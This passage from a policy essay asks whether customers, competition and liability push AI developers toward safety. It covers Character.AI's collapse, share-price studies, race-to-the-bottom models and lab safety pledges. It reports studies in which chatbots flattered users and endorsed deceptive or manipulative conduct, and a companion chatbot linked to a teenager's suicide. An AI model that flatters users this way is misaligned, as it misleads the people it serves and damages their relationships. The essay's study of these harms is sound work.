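
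The market for AI has not collapsed like this, because buyers can check much of what they pay for, such as whether code runs. But some qualities are hidden from them. If a developer spends an extra $50 million looking for rare but dangerous behaviour, its model may give a customer the same answers as before, so the customer has no reason to pay more. We should therefore expect AI to sell well while developers spend too little on safety that buyers can't check.

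Rare faults are hard for customers to detect, even after long use. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice in one conversation out of 100,000. Someone who has ten conversations a day has less than a 4% chance of getting such advice in a year, and will reasonably think the product is fine. If 100 million people use it that much, it gives such advice 10,000 times a day.

Reporters and researchers can pool these experiences, but bad publicity doesn't reliably lead to a public response. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyses 962 AI incidents from a database of media reports. Only 48 of them, about 5%, were tagged as having a response from the developer, the company using the system or anyone else. The true share is presumably higher because some companies fixed problems without announcing it, but customers can't reward fixes they don't know about.

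Outside auditors would help by raising q, the chance of being found out. A developer with a good safety record has a reason to pay for an audit to prove it, while one with a bad record has a reason to refuse. Customers might take that refusal as a sign of a bad record.

### Customers who prefer flattery

Even a fault customers experience every day may not drive them away, because they may like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

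The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI's response to it. In the other, they talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Some got flattering responses and others got responses that challenged them more.

The flattered participants became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model's competence and morals more, and were more willing to use it again. This counts heavily against the market argument, because participants gave higher ratings to the more harmful advice.

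People who say they would return to an AI may not do so, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a study of repeated conversations about personal dilemmas, let participants choose which AI to use. A majority chose the flattering one over more balanced alternatives. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, rather than for the quality of its advice. By the end, people who had used the flattering AI were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to their close friends and family.

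Some users do object to flattery from chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT and reports that in about 1.3% of them, users said flattery had damaged their trust. One wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." Other users welcomed the validation and thought it had helped their mental health, and some of them may well be right.

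Customers' preference for flattering AI can be strong. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

A supporter of the market can reasonably argue against banning flattery on the grounds that adults are entitled to agreeable company, even if it isn't good for them. But that argument doesn't support the claim that customers steer AI towards beneficial systems, and it overlooks the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't get an apology.

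### People who never bought anything

Customers have even less reason to leave when a product harms only other people. An employer may never find out that the screening software it bought unfairly rejects some job applicants, and may not mind as long as the people it hires are good.

The AI Incident Database (2026), which collects reports of harm from AI, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Twelve fall in a category that includes impersonation and the use of someone's face or voice without permission. Another five involve issues such as applicant scoring, rent-setting and layoffs. In many such cases, the system does just what its user wants.

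In January 2026, many people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. The company first restricted image generation on its social network X to paying customers. It tightened the rules further after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. Here q was close to 1 because the abuse was widely known, but the women in the pictures were not customers who could cancel a subscription.

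Customers sometimes act on other people's behalf, as they do when they choose fair-trade coffee. When OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military use, Anthropic's Claude app went to the top of Apple's US download chart. But this kind of pressure depends on a simple story in the news, and it tends to fade as news coverage declines.

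Some conservatives also doubt the market. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026) that "The market will not correct these issues on its own." He thinks delay let social media companies entrench their power and harm users almost irreversibly. He wants clear rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, but not heavy regulation. Much of his concern is for children, who are often keen customers but poor judges of what is good for them.

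### The rise and sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, had many such customers. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, opened it to the public in September 2022. The next year it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, in a round led by Andreessen's firm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It later had 20 million monthly users, most of them in their twenties or younger. Judged by how much customers used it, the product was excellent. The Decoder reported that they spent an average of 80 minutes a day on it, more than people spent on Instagram.

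In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a breakdown closely tied to a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot character, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). His mother sued the company behind it that October, and other families followed.

Two months before her lawsuit, Google had paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. Character.AI used part of the money to buy out its investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. The threat Klein and Leffler describe works on owners who expect to still own the company when customers find out. Character.AI's founders and investors had taken a large profit before the first lawsuit made headlines.

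Character.AI had already given minors a separate model and added warnings about excessive use when it announced, on 29 October 2025, that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) both linked the decision to lawsuits and regulatory pressure. Neither mentioned customers leaving, and the ban turned away users who wanted to stay.

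Meetali Jain, a lawyer for some of the families, objected in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", since some adults are vulnerable too. The company settled several of the lawsuits in January 2026.

On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its accounts suggest that the operational problems alone were enough to bankrupt it. Between January and August it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, Bot Mutiny reports. At that rate of spending, it would have lost more than $4 million even in its best month, before legal costs. Koebler (2026)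 reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company told the court legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

Customers may have played some part. Clank's *Character.AI Review 2026* (2026) reports that monthly users fell from 28 million in mid-2024 to 20 million by January 2026, and describes poor user ratings. The user counts are outside estimates, and people may have left because of advertisements, cheaper models or the new restrictions. Customers don't seem to have turned against AI companions in general. Such apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

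Most of the correction on safety therefore seems to have come from lawsuits and the threat of legislation, while computing costs caused most of the financial damage. This gives defenders of the market some support, because the families relied largely on ordinary law and the company changed its product. But the ban on open-ended chats for minors came more than a year and a half after Setzer's death. The company had also never made the steady profit that is supposed to give firms a reason to behave well, and its hope of making a profit depended on keeping people talking.

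The platform has survived the bankruptcy. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm incorporated less than three weeks earlier, had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology for $20 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the new owner is committed to the same safety standards. A court must still approve the sale. The attorneys general of 42 states had tried to stop the sale of users' data, which they said included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company has since said it won't transfer the minors' accounts.

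### Share prices after AI failures

If customers punish harmful AI, investors should expect it, and share prices should fall when a system fails. Economists test this with event studies. They estimate how a share price would normally have moved, given what the whole market did, and subtract that from its actual movement. If a share that usually follows the market falls by 2% on a day when the market rises by 1%, its abnormal return is −3%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative effect.

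| Study | Event | Effect on share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 120 AI failures at listed companies | Falls, larger at small firms |
| Durongkadej and colleagues | AI incidents at five US financial firms | −21.04% on average, and −0.13% for the industry over three days |
| Ceccarelli and Wang | Release of ChatGPT | Firms with the worst social and environmental ratings did about 4 percentage points worse than those with the best |

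The 21% average loss in firm value reported in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) is hard to take at face value. Companies typically lose about 1% of their value after a cyberattack. With only five firms in the sample, one that had other troubles at the time could account for most of the average.

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, used a much larger sample of about 1,800 US firms, but they studied a product launch rather than an accident. They excluded technology companies to focus on firms that use AI rather than develop it. Over the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the shares of the worst-rated fifth of firms fell by 2.9% relative to what overall market movements would predict, and those of the best-rated fifth rose by about 1%. Ratings for privacy and data security mattered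 most, and the effect was much stronger among firms with high exposure to AI. But in the first few days the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and over a longer window more unrelated news can affect share prices.

Analysts did not cut their profit forecasts more for the badly rated firms than for the others. So investors seem to have feared a disaster, perhaps a data breach or a fine, rather than a steady loss of customers. That fear can still discourage carelessness, since investors demand a higher return from firms they consider risky. But the investors who accepted the risk did well. Among firms with high exposure to AI, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated and bet against the best-rated gained about 55% in 2023 and 2024, before trading costs.

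One company's mistake is also hard to separate from news about the whole industry. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that AI news about one firm often moves the shares of others. If a failure lowers one company's share price by 5% and its whole industry's by 3%, a study that uses the industry as its benchmark will find a loss of only 2%. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard turned out to contain a factual mistake. Microsoft had just announced its own AI search engine, so nobody knows how much of the loss the mistake caused.

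Studies of incidents can include only failures that became public. They estimate what a company loses when people find out, which is the π/r in Klein and Leffler's condition, but they can't estimate q, because nobody has a list of the failures that stayed hidden. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares in the years these studies cover.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, provide the best share-price evidence for the market argument. They found that AI failures lowered the value of the companies responsible, and that recent failures did so more than earlier ones, which suggests that investors are paying more attention. Investors punished inaccurate systems most, followed by unsafe ones and those that violated privacy, and punished unfair systems least. This may be because paying customers usually notice wrong answers, while the people an unfair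 system turns down often aren't customers.

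## Does competition make developers more careful or less?

Customers often can't judge how safe an AI system is, but rival developers have the expertise to do so and a motive to point out each other's mistakes. Competition might therefore make developers more careful than customers alone would. It might also make them less careful, because a developer that spends three extra months on tests gives its rivals time to overtake it.

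Amodei calls competition that makes developers more careful a "race to the top". He writes that Anthropic has tried since its founding to show that a firm can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety. In a race to the bottom, each firm cuts corners because it expects the others to. Both races can happen at once. Labs might compete to have a chatbot that never gives out bomb recipes while they all skimp on tests that nobody outside sees.

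### What the firm leaves out

Suppose a developer can launch a model now or spend some months making it safer first. Launching now earns it an extra g but adds p to the chance of a disaster. A disaster would cost the developer F in lost business and damages, and would cost everyone else O. The developer will slow down only if

pF > g

while society as a whole would want it to slow down if

p(F + O) > g

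Suppose launching early is worth $2 billion to a firm but adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the firm $50 billion and other people $500 billion. The firm's expected loss is $0.5 billion, so it launches early. The expected loss to everyone, including the firm, is $5.5 billion, so society would be better off if it waited. The firm's interests and society's conflict whenever the added chance of disaster is between about 0.36% and 4%. Below that range the risk is worth taking for both, and above it for neither.

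The firm in this example knows the odds and means no harm, but it doesn't count losses that it won't have to pay. If the law could make it pay $200 billion after a disaster, it would slow down on its own.

A supporter of the market can object that the second condition leaves out the people who benefit from speed. If launching sooner would also bring customers more than $3.5 billion in benefits they don't pay for, such as earlier cures, then society should want the launch too. This objection is probably decisive for many AI products. Careful firms may also win extra business. If caution brought in an extra $1.5 billion or more from customers who value safety, the firm would slow down out of self-interest, which is how a race to the top would have to work.

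### Racing to the precipice

So far the firm has had no particular rival. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models n teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for all the teams.

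The teams also dislike losing. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e is what Armstrong and his colleagues call "enmity". When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

First suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team shaves a little off its safety level, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning is worth es more than losing. But it would have won anyway in one race out of n, and in those races it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The gain and the loss balance at

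s = μ/(ne)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)). If everyone knows everything, only the leader's lead over the second team matters. The leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is that lead, because the second team would have to take an unattractively large risk to beat it.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, the value at which the largest possible advantage in skill is worth as much as skipping all safety work.

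| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know where they stand. A team that doesn't know this has less reason to gamble than one that knows it is slightly behind. Real labs know roughly where they stand, since they can test a competitor's model on the day it comes out.

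The model also identifies conditions under which a race is safe without outside intervention. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader will be fully safe when its lead is at least as large as e. Two teams with little enmity can also be safe if skill matters much more than cutting corners, and zero enmity removes the problem. These conditions don't describe the end of 2026 very well. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, and many people in Washington would regard a Chinese victory as a catastrophe in itself.

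The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single prize and that safety work only slows a team down. OpenAI's training on people's ratings, by contrast, made its AI models both safer and more popular. In the model, fewer teams are better for safety, and a single team with no rivals would choose full safety. That result is awkward for anyone who wants AI to be both safe and competitive.

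### When companies copy whoever is winning

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, study companies that imitate their more successful competitors instead of calculating the best strategy. Two companies compete for a large prize. An unsafe company works s times as fast as a safe one and usually beats it to the market, but with probability r a disaster leaves it with nothing. If nobody checks on the companies, they settle into safe behaviour when

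r > 1 − 1/(3s)

but their combined profits are higher with safe behaviour whenever

r > 1 − 1/s

The preprint states both conditions in terms of the chance of avoiding disaster, and its inequality signs are reversed. If skipping precautions makes a company 50% faster, the two limits are 78% and 33%. Bova and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where companies behave unsafely even though they would be better off if they all behaved safely. If the speed advantage is only 10%, the zone runs from about 9% to 70%.

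In the model, no intervention is needed outside the zone. Above it, the danger to a company's own business is enough to keep the company careful, and below it, the companies' combined interests favour speed. So the market argument is right about extreme recklessness and trivial risks. But the zone's lower limit is based only on the companies' own profits. Counting harm to outsiders, as in the $500 billion example, would lower that limit.

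To deal with the zone, Bova and colleagues examine a scheme in which every company must hire a private regulator that the government has licensed. Good regulators cost more to run and catch 60% of unsafe companies, while cheap ones catch none. Companies can see which kind they face. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails because companies behave when a good regulator is watching. The regulator then earns no bounties and stops paying for expertise, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

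"Vigilant incentives" work better. The government pays every regulator in advance and takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed something. In the model, this makes good regulation worthwhile if the payment exceeds its extra cost, though some regulators still become complacent. If the payments are too generous, regulators hold companies back even when the risks are low. The scheme also needs a government able to notice what the regulators missed, so it can't run entirely on private initiative.

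### What developers promised

The best evidence for a race to the top is that developers adopted safety policies before any law required them to. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. The policy set out which dangerous abilities the company would test for and what safeguards it would need before going further. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies. Governments had pressed for the promises, but the labs had worked out most of the content themselves. This is one reason Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, advise regulators to start with broad principles. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but also that developers' incentives don't match the public interest.

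The policies have since become more conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to decide that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Anthropic already had a similar clause in its policy, reasoning that its own model would add little to a danger someone else had already created. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that one developer's safeguards have much less value to society if the rest of the industry doesn't adopt them.

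In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. The policy now separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

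These clauses are reasonable for each company individually, and OpenAI's even requires it to keep stricter safeguards than the competitor that prompted the change. But a promise to be stricter than the least careful competitor provides little protection if that competitor does almost nothing. Such clauses also mean that one reckless release can lead every other developer to loosen its safeguards, so the policies are weakest in the kind of race they were meant to prevent.

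Competition seems to have shortened testing too. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check new models, when it had once allowed months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may well be true, but outsiders can't easily check whether the tests are as thorough as before.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to score 16 companies on how well each had kept the eight commitments it made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company can guard its weights well without describing how, so these scores measure openness as well as conduct.

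A clearer lapse came in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best models available, weeks before publishing its safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promise it made in Seoul, which Google denied. Google delayed the report rather than refusing to publish it, but safety reports are most useful before people start using the model.

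### Moonshot gives something up

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot deliberately reduced its new model's hacking ability. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of how it measured and reduced the ability frank and unusual for a product launch.

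Moonshot published the weights of its new Kimi model on 4 November, as it had promised. After that it could no longer withdraw the model or watch for misuse, so it had a strong reason to curb the model's hacking ability before release. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports the decision amid growing fears that autonomous AI will increase hacking. The decision is also a counterexample to the common assumption that Chinese labs will use any restraint elsewhere to get ahead.

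Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over its previous model, which had scored 33%, so the model it released was still far better at hacking. Skilled users can also train an open model on the missing material themselves. Few customers choose a model for its ability to break into computers, so g was probably small. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the model led all open models on an independent index by 3 December. Moonshot's decision shows that a developer will give up some dangerous ability when it loses little business by doing so. The decision would be stronger evidence for the market argument if the company had given up coding ability, which customers pay for and which overlaps with hacking.

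### The September dispute

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on Saturday 12 September 2026. The same day, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, soon backed a slowdown too. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports Altman's view that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be. He accepted that monitoring and written safety cases would be costly but said that "Pacing will be well worth this cost".

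One firm copied a competitor's safety promise within hours, as should happen in a race to the top. But making the promise was much easier than slowing down, and critics doubt how much the evaluators could do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are there because the law requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn much less than the lab employees they work beside, he expects them to apply for jobs at the lab. In terms of the vigilant-incentives model, the plan provides inspectors but gives nobody the power to take back their pay when they miss something.

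The harder part of Amodei's plan was getting labs to agree on standards and pace, for which he wanted the antitrust waiver. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had explained the legal difficulty in June. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn deals to limit output without hearing any justification, and an agreement to stop releasing models closely resembles such a deal. Even if a court did weigh the effects, safety might not count in the labs' favour, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

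Felstead compares several versions of a scheme in which a lab pauses after its model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The legal risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, moderate if each lab makes a separate contract with the same auditor, and large if the labs sign a formal agreement. The features that would keep labs to a pause, such as checks and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

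Others think the labs exaggerate the antitrust problem. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Altman said on 14 September that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and the next day the company confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

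Four consumers sued on 18 September. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, their complaint relies almost entirely on these public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They don't claim that the safety fears are fake. They want triple damages and an injunction.

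Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who called the plan a cartel, objected in his reply to the essay that a handful of powerful labs in one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance. He said rules for something so important "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". An agreed pace would also suit whichever company is ahead. Karpf says Anthropic is currently winning the race and is still preparing to go public, while OpenAI has put off doing so until 2027.

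Huang's reply at Dreamforce was much simpler. Ingham reports that Huang thinks each company should go at full speed and pause whenever control seems to be slipping. On this view, labs need neither a waiver nor an agreement, because any of them can stop on its own. Altman said something similar on the same stage. According to Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), he called it dangerous to say that a lab will slow down only if its competitors do, because safety is each company's own responsibility.

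### Can each firm pause alone?

Huang is right about the law, and OpenAI has shown that a company can slow down alone. It slowed its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face, without an agreement, and stayed in business. Huang's rule also works when the danger is obvious. In the $2 billion example, a firm that estimates the added chance of disaster at more than 4% will stop out of self-interest.

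But the same firm will continue at a 1% risk, when society would want it to stop at anything above 0.36%. A 1% risk probably doesn't feel like losing control. Under Huang's rule, firms should stop when the danger is plain to them, which they already have good reason to do. The rule gives them no reason to stop at risks they would accept but society would not. OpenAI's slowdown fits this, since it came after the attack had revealed the risk.

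The rule also relies on every lab to judge the risk correctly. Suppose five labs could each build the same dangerous system, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one lab builds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

A pause by one lab may also achieve little, even if that lab cares about everybody. Suppose it pauses, competitors take over its business, and the chance of disaster falls only from 1% to 0.8%. The lab has given up $2 billion to reduce expected losses by $1.1 billion. It could reasonably decide that it would do more good by staying in the race and spending the $2 billion on safety research. Anthropic has used this kind of reasoning. Felstead quotes its warning that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without leading to any wider deliberation. He also recalls a 2023 open letter that asked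 all labs to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

An agreement to slow down changes the calculation because much of g is business taken from competitors. Suppose $1.7 billion of the $2 billion comes from getting ahead of other labs and only $0.3 billion from new sales. If every lab slows down together, each gives up just $0.3 billion, which is less than its own expected loss of $0.5 billion. All of them would then choose to slow down, even if they ignored harm to outsiders. An estimate Amodei gave at Dreamforce, reported by Huxiu, suggests that a joint slowdown would cost fairly little. He said businesses have so far captured only 5% to 10% of the value available from existing models, so labs would have plenty to sell even if the models stopped improving.

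So Huang's reply fails in the cases that worry Amodei most, but the same calculation supports Gomez. Labs that have agreed not to compete on speed have less reason to care about what customers lose by waiting. If an earlier launch would bring customers $10 billion in benefits, society would accept a 1% risk, since the expected loss is $5.5 billion, but the labs in the agreement would still prefer to wait. They could also exaggerate p whenever they wanted less competition, and few outsiders could contradict them. This is a good reason to have someone other than the labs decide how dangerous the models are.

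An agreement would also be hard to enforce. A lab that secretly kept going after the others slowed down could win the whole $1.7 billion from them, so the agreement would depend on the evaluators catching it. The agreement also wouldn't bind labs that never joined. If American labs stopped improving their models' hacking ability, the best open models might catch up within six or seven months.

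## Can existing law and insurance make developers pay for harm?

A developer may accept a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of harm to other people because it doesn't expect to pay for that harm. Courts could change that decision without any rule about AI by making the developer compensate the people it harms.

American law offers several ways to make a developer pay for harm. In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a firm fails to take reasonable care if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. A planner who cared about everyone would make much the same comparison.

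Product liability is stricter than negligence about some defects. If a bottle leaves the factory cracked and bursts, the maker pays even if it took every care. But when a chatbot encourages self-harm, the fault is usually in the design rather than in one faulty copy. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that influential guidance for American judges changed the approach to design defects in 1998. Judges now tend to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. State attorneys general can also sue on the public's behalf, which helps when thousands of people have each lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

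### The case for the laws we have

*Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026) argues that AI is already regulated because general law applies to conduct, whatever technology people use. Fraud law covers voice cloning, civil rights law covers hiring software, and antitrust law covers price-fixing by algorithm. For negligence, Chisholm cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but a British Columbia tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer about 800 Canadian dollars.

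Chisholm also thinks judges learn better than legislators. Thousands of judges decide real disputes and adjust the law case by case, while a statute written in a panic may lock in a wrong guess for decades. He doesn't rule out new rules, but he thinks lawmakers who want one before anybody is hurt should name the danger, show why current law can't deal with it and write something narrow.

Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows division, draws on the history of encryption. Neely (2026) reports in *AI regulation* that his essay of 29 September describes a long series of attempts to control a core technology, followed by abuse of the controls. The history gives him good evidence. In the 1990s, American export rules made software companies ship deliberately weak encryption abroad. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it, so attackers could read traffic that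 was supposed to be secure. *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an interview that Andreessen's firm published in July, also discusses why existing laws may already cover many of AI's risks.

People who prefer existing law disagree about who should pay. Huang wants liability large enough to stop a lab. *A guide to crafting a liability regime*, from Andreessen's firm a16z, would focus liability on people who use AI harmfully. It warns that crippling fines for what others do with a general-purpose tool would discourage founders from making one. Focusing on users is reasonable when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write letters. But if courts pursued only users, developers would have little reason to care about harm to strangers.

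### Liability and regulation together

Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded the data company Palantir, said in an interview that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, and David Sacks promoted the interview. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees about liability but objects to Lonsdale and Sacks using it as an argument against regulation. He points out that aviation has both, and he doubts that commercial flying would be safe without both. He also quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who replied to Sacks that someone would still have to pass new laws on AI or work out how the current ones apply.

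At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley thought that the firms a new agency was meant to watch would probably capture it, and asked Gary Marcus, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that nobody knew how some laws applied to AI. Hawley was amazed that anyone could think courts were slower than Congress. Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

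Europe has had to write new law to make liability work. A revised directive on product liability, which EU countries must apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. It also lets judges presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof excessively difficult. American judges are still working out whether AI counts as a product. In the Character.AI litigation, a federal judge allowed product liability claims to go ahead in May 2025, but the company settled before trial. Settlements like this compensate families but leave later judges with fewer rulings to learn from, which weakens Chisholm's point about case-by-case learning.

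Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies are using catastrophic risk as a reason to escape the law that already applies to them. They have asked for an antitrust exemption, a regulator of their own and a ban on states enforcing their own laws. Like Chisholm, Teachout trusts ordinary law, and she would strengthen private lawsuits and protection for whistleblowers. She would also add safety laws, which he is reluctant to do.

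Teachout expects liability to work mainly by deterring investors from funding products that could bring ruinous lawsuits. It probably does work this way for many products. But investors have put enormous sums into labs whose own leaders warn of catastrophe, perhaps because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth.

### When lawsuits work better than rules

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell published the standard comparison of liability and regulation, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He argued that the choice between them depends on who knows most about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

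Liability leaves the choice of precautions to firms, which is an advantage when they know more than regulators. AI developers nearly always do. They see the test results first, and a regulator would have struggled to predict that OpenAI's agents would set up a message board. On this factor alone, Shavell's reasoning supports Chisholm.

But liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers. If a lab investigates a risk and records its concerns in a memo, a plaintiff can later use the memo to show that the lab knew. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Partly for that reason, he calls liability after the fact "in certain respects perverse" if it is the only control. He wants government or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate properly.

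The second problem is that a firm can't pay more than it is worth. If a firm worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, it can pay for at most a tenth of it. A precaution that removes a 1% chance of this disaster would save society $10 billion on average, but would save the firm at most $1 billion. The firm therefore has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on it, even if every victim would win in court. If the firm also thinks it has an even chance of escaping a judgment, the most it will spend falls to $500 million.

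The limit also removes any financial reason to make a huge disaster smaller. Once the harm passes $100 billion, the firm loses the same amount whether it causes $200 billion of damage or $5 trillion. A higher valuation would help less than it seems to, because much of an AI company's value is expected future profit, which investors would stop expecting after a catastrophe. The Californian power company PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 facing an estimated $30 billion or more in wildfire claims. Many people who had lost their homes were eventually paid partly in company shares and received only about 70% of what they were owed.

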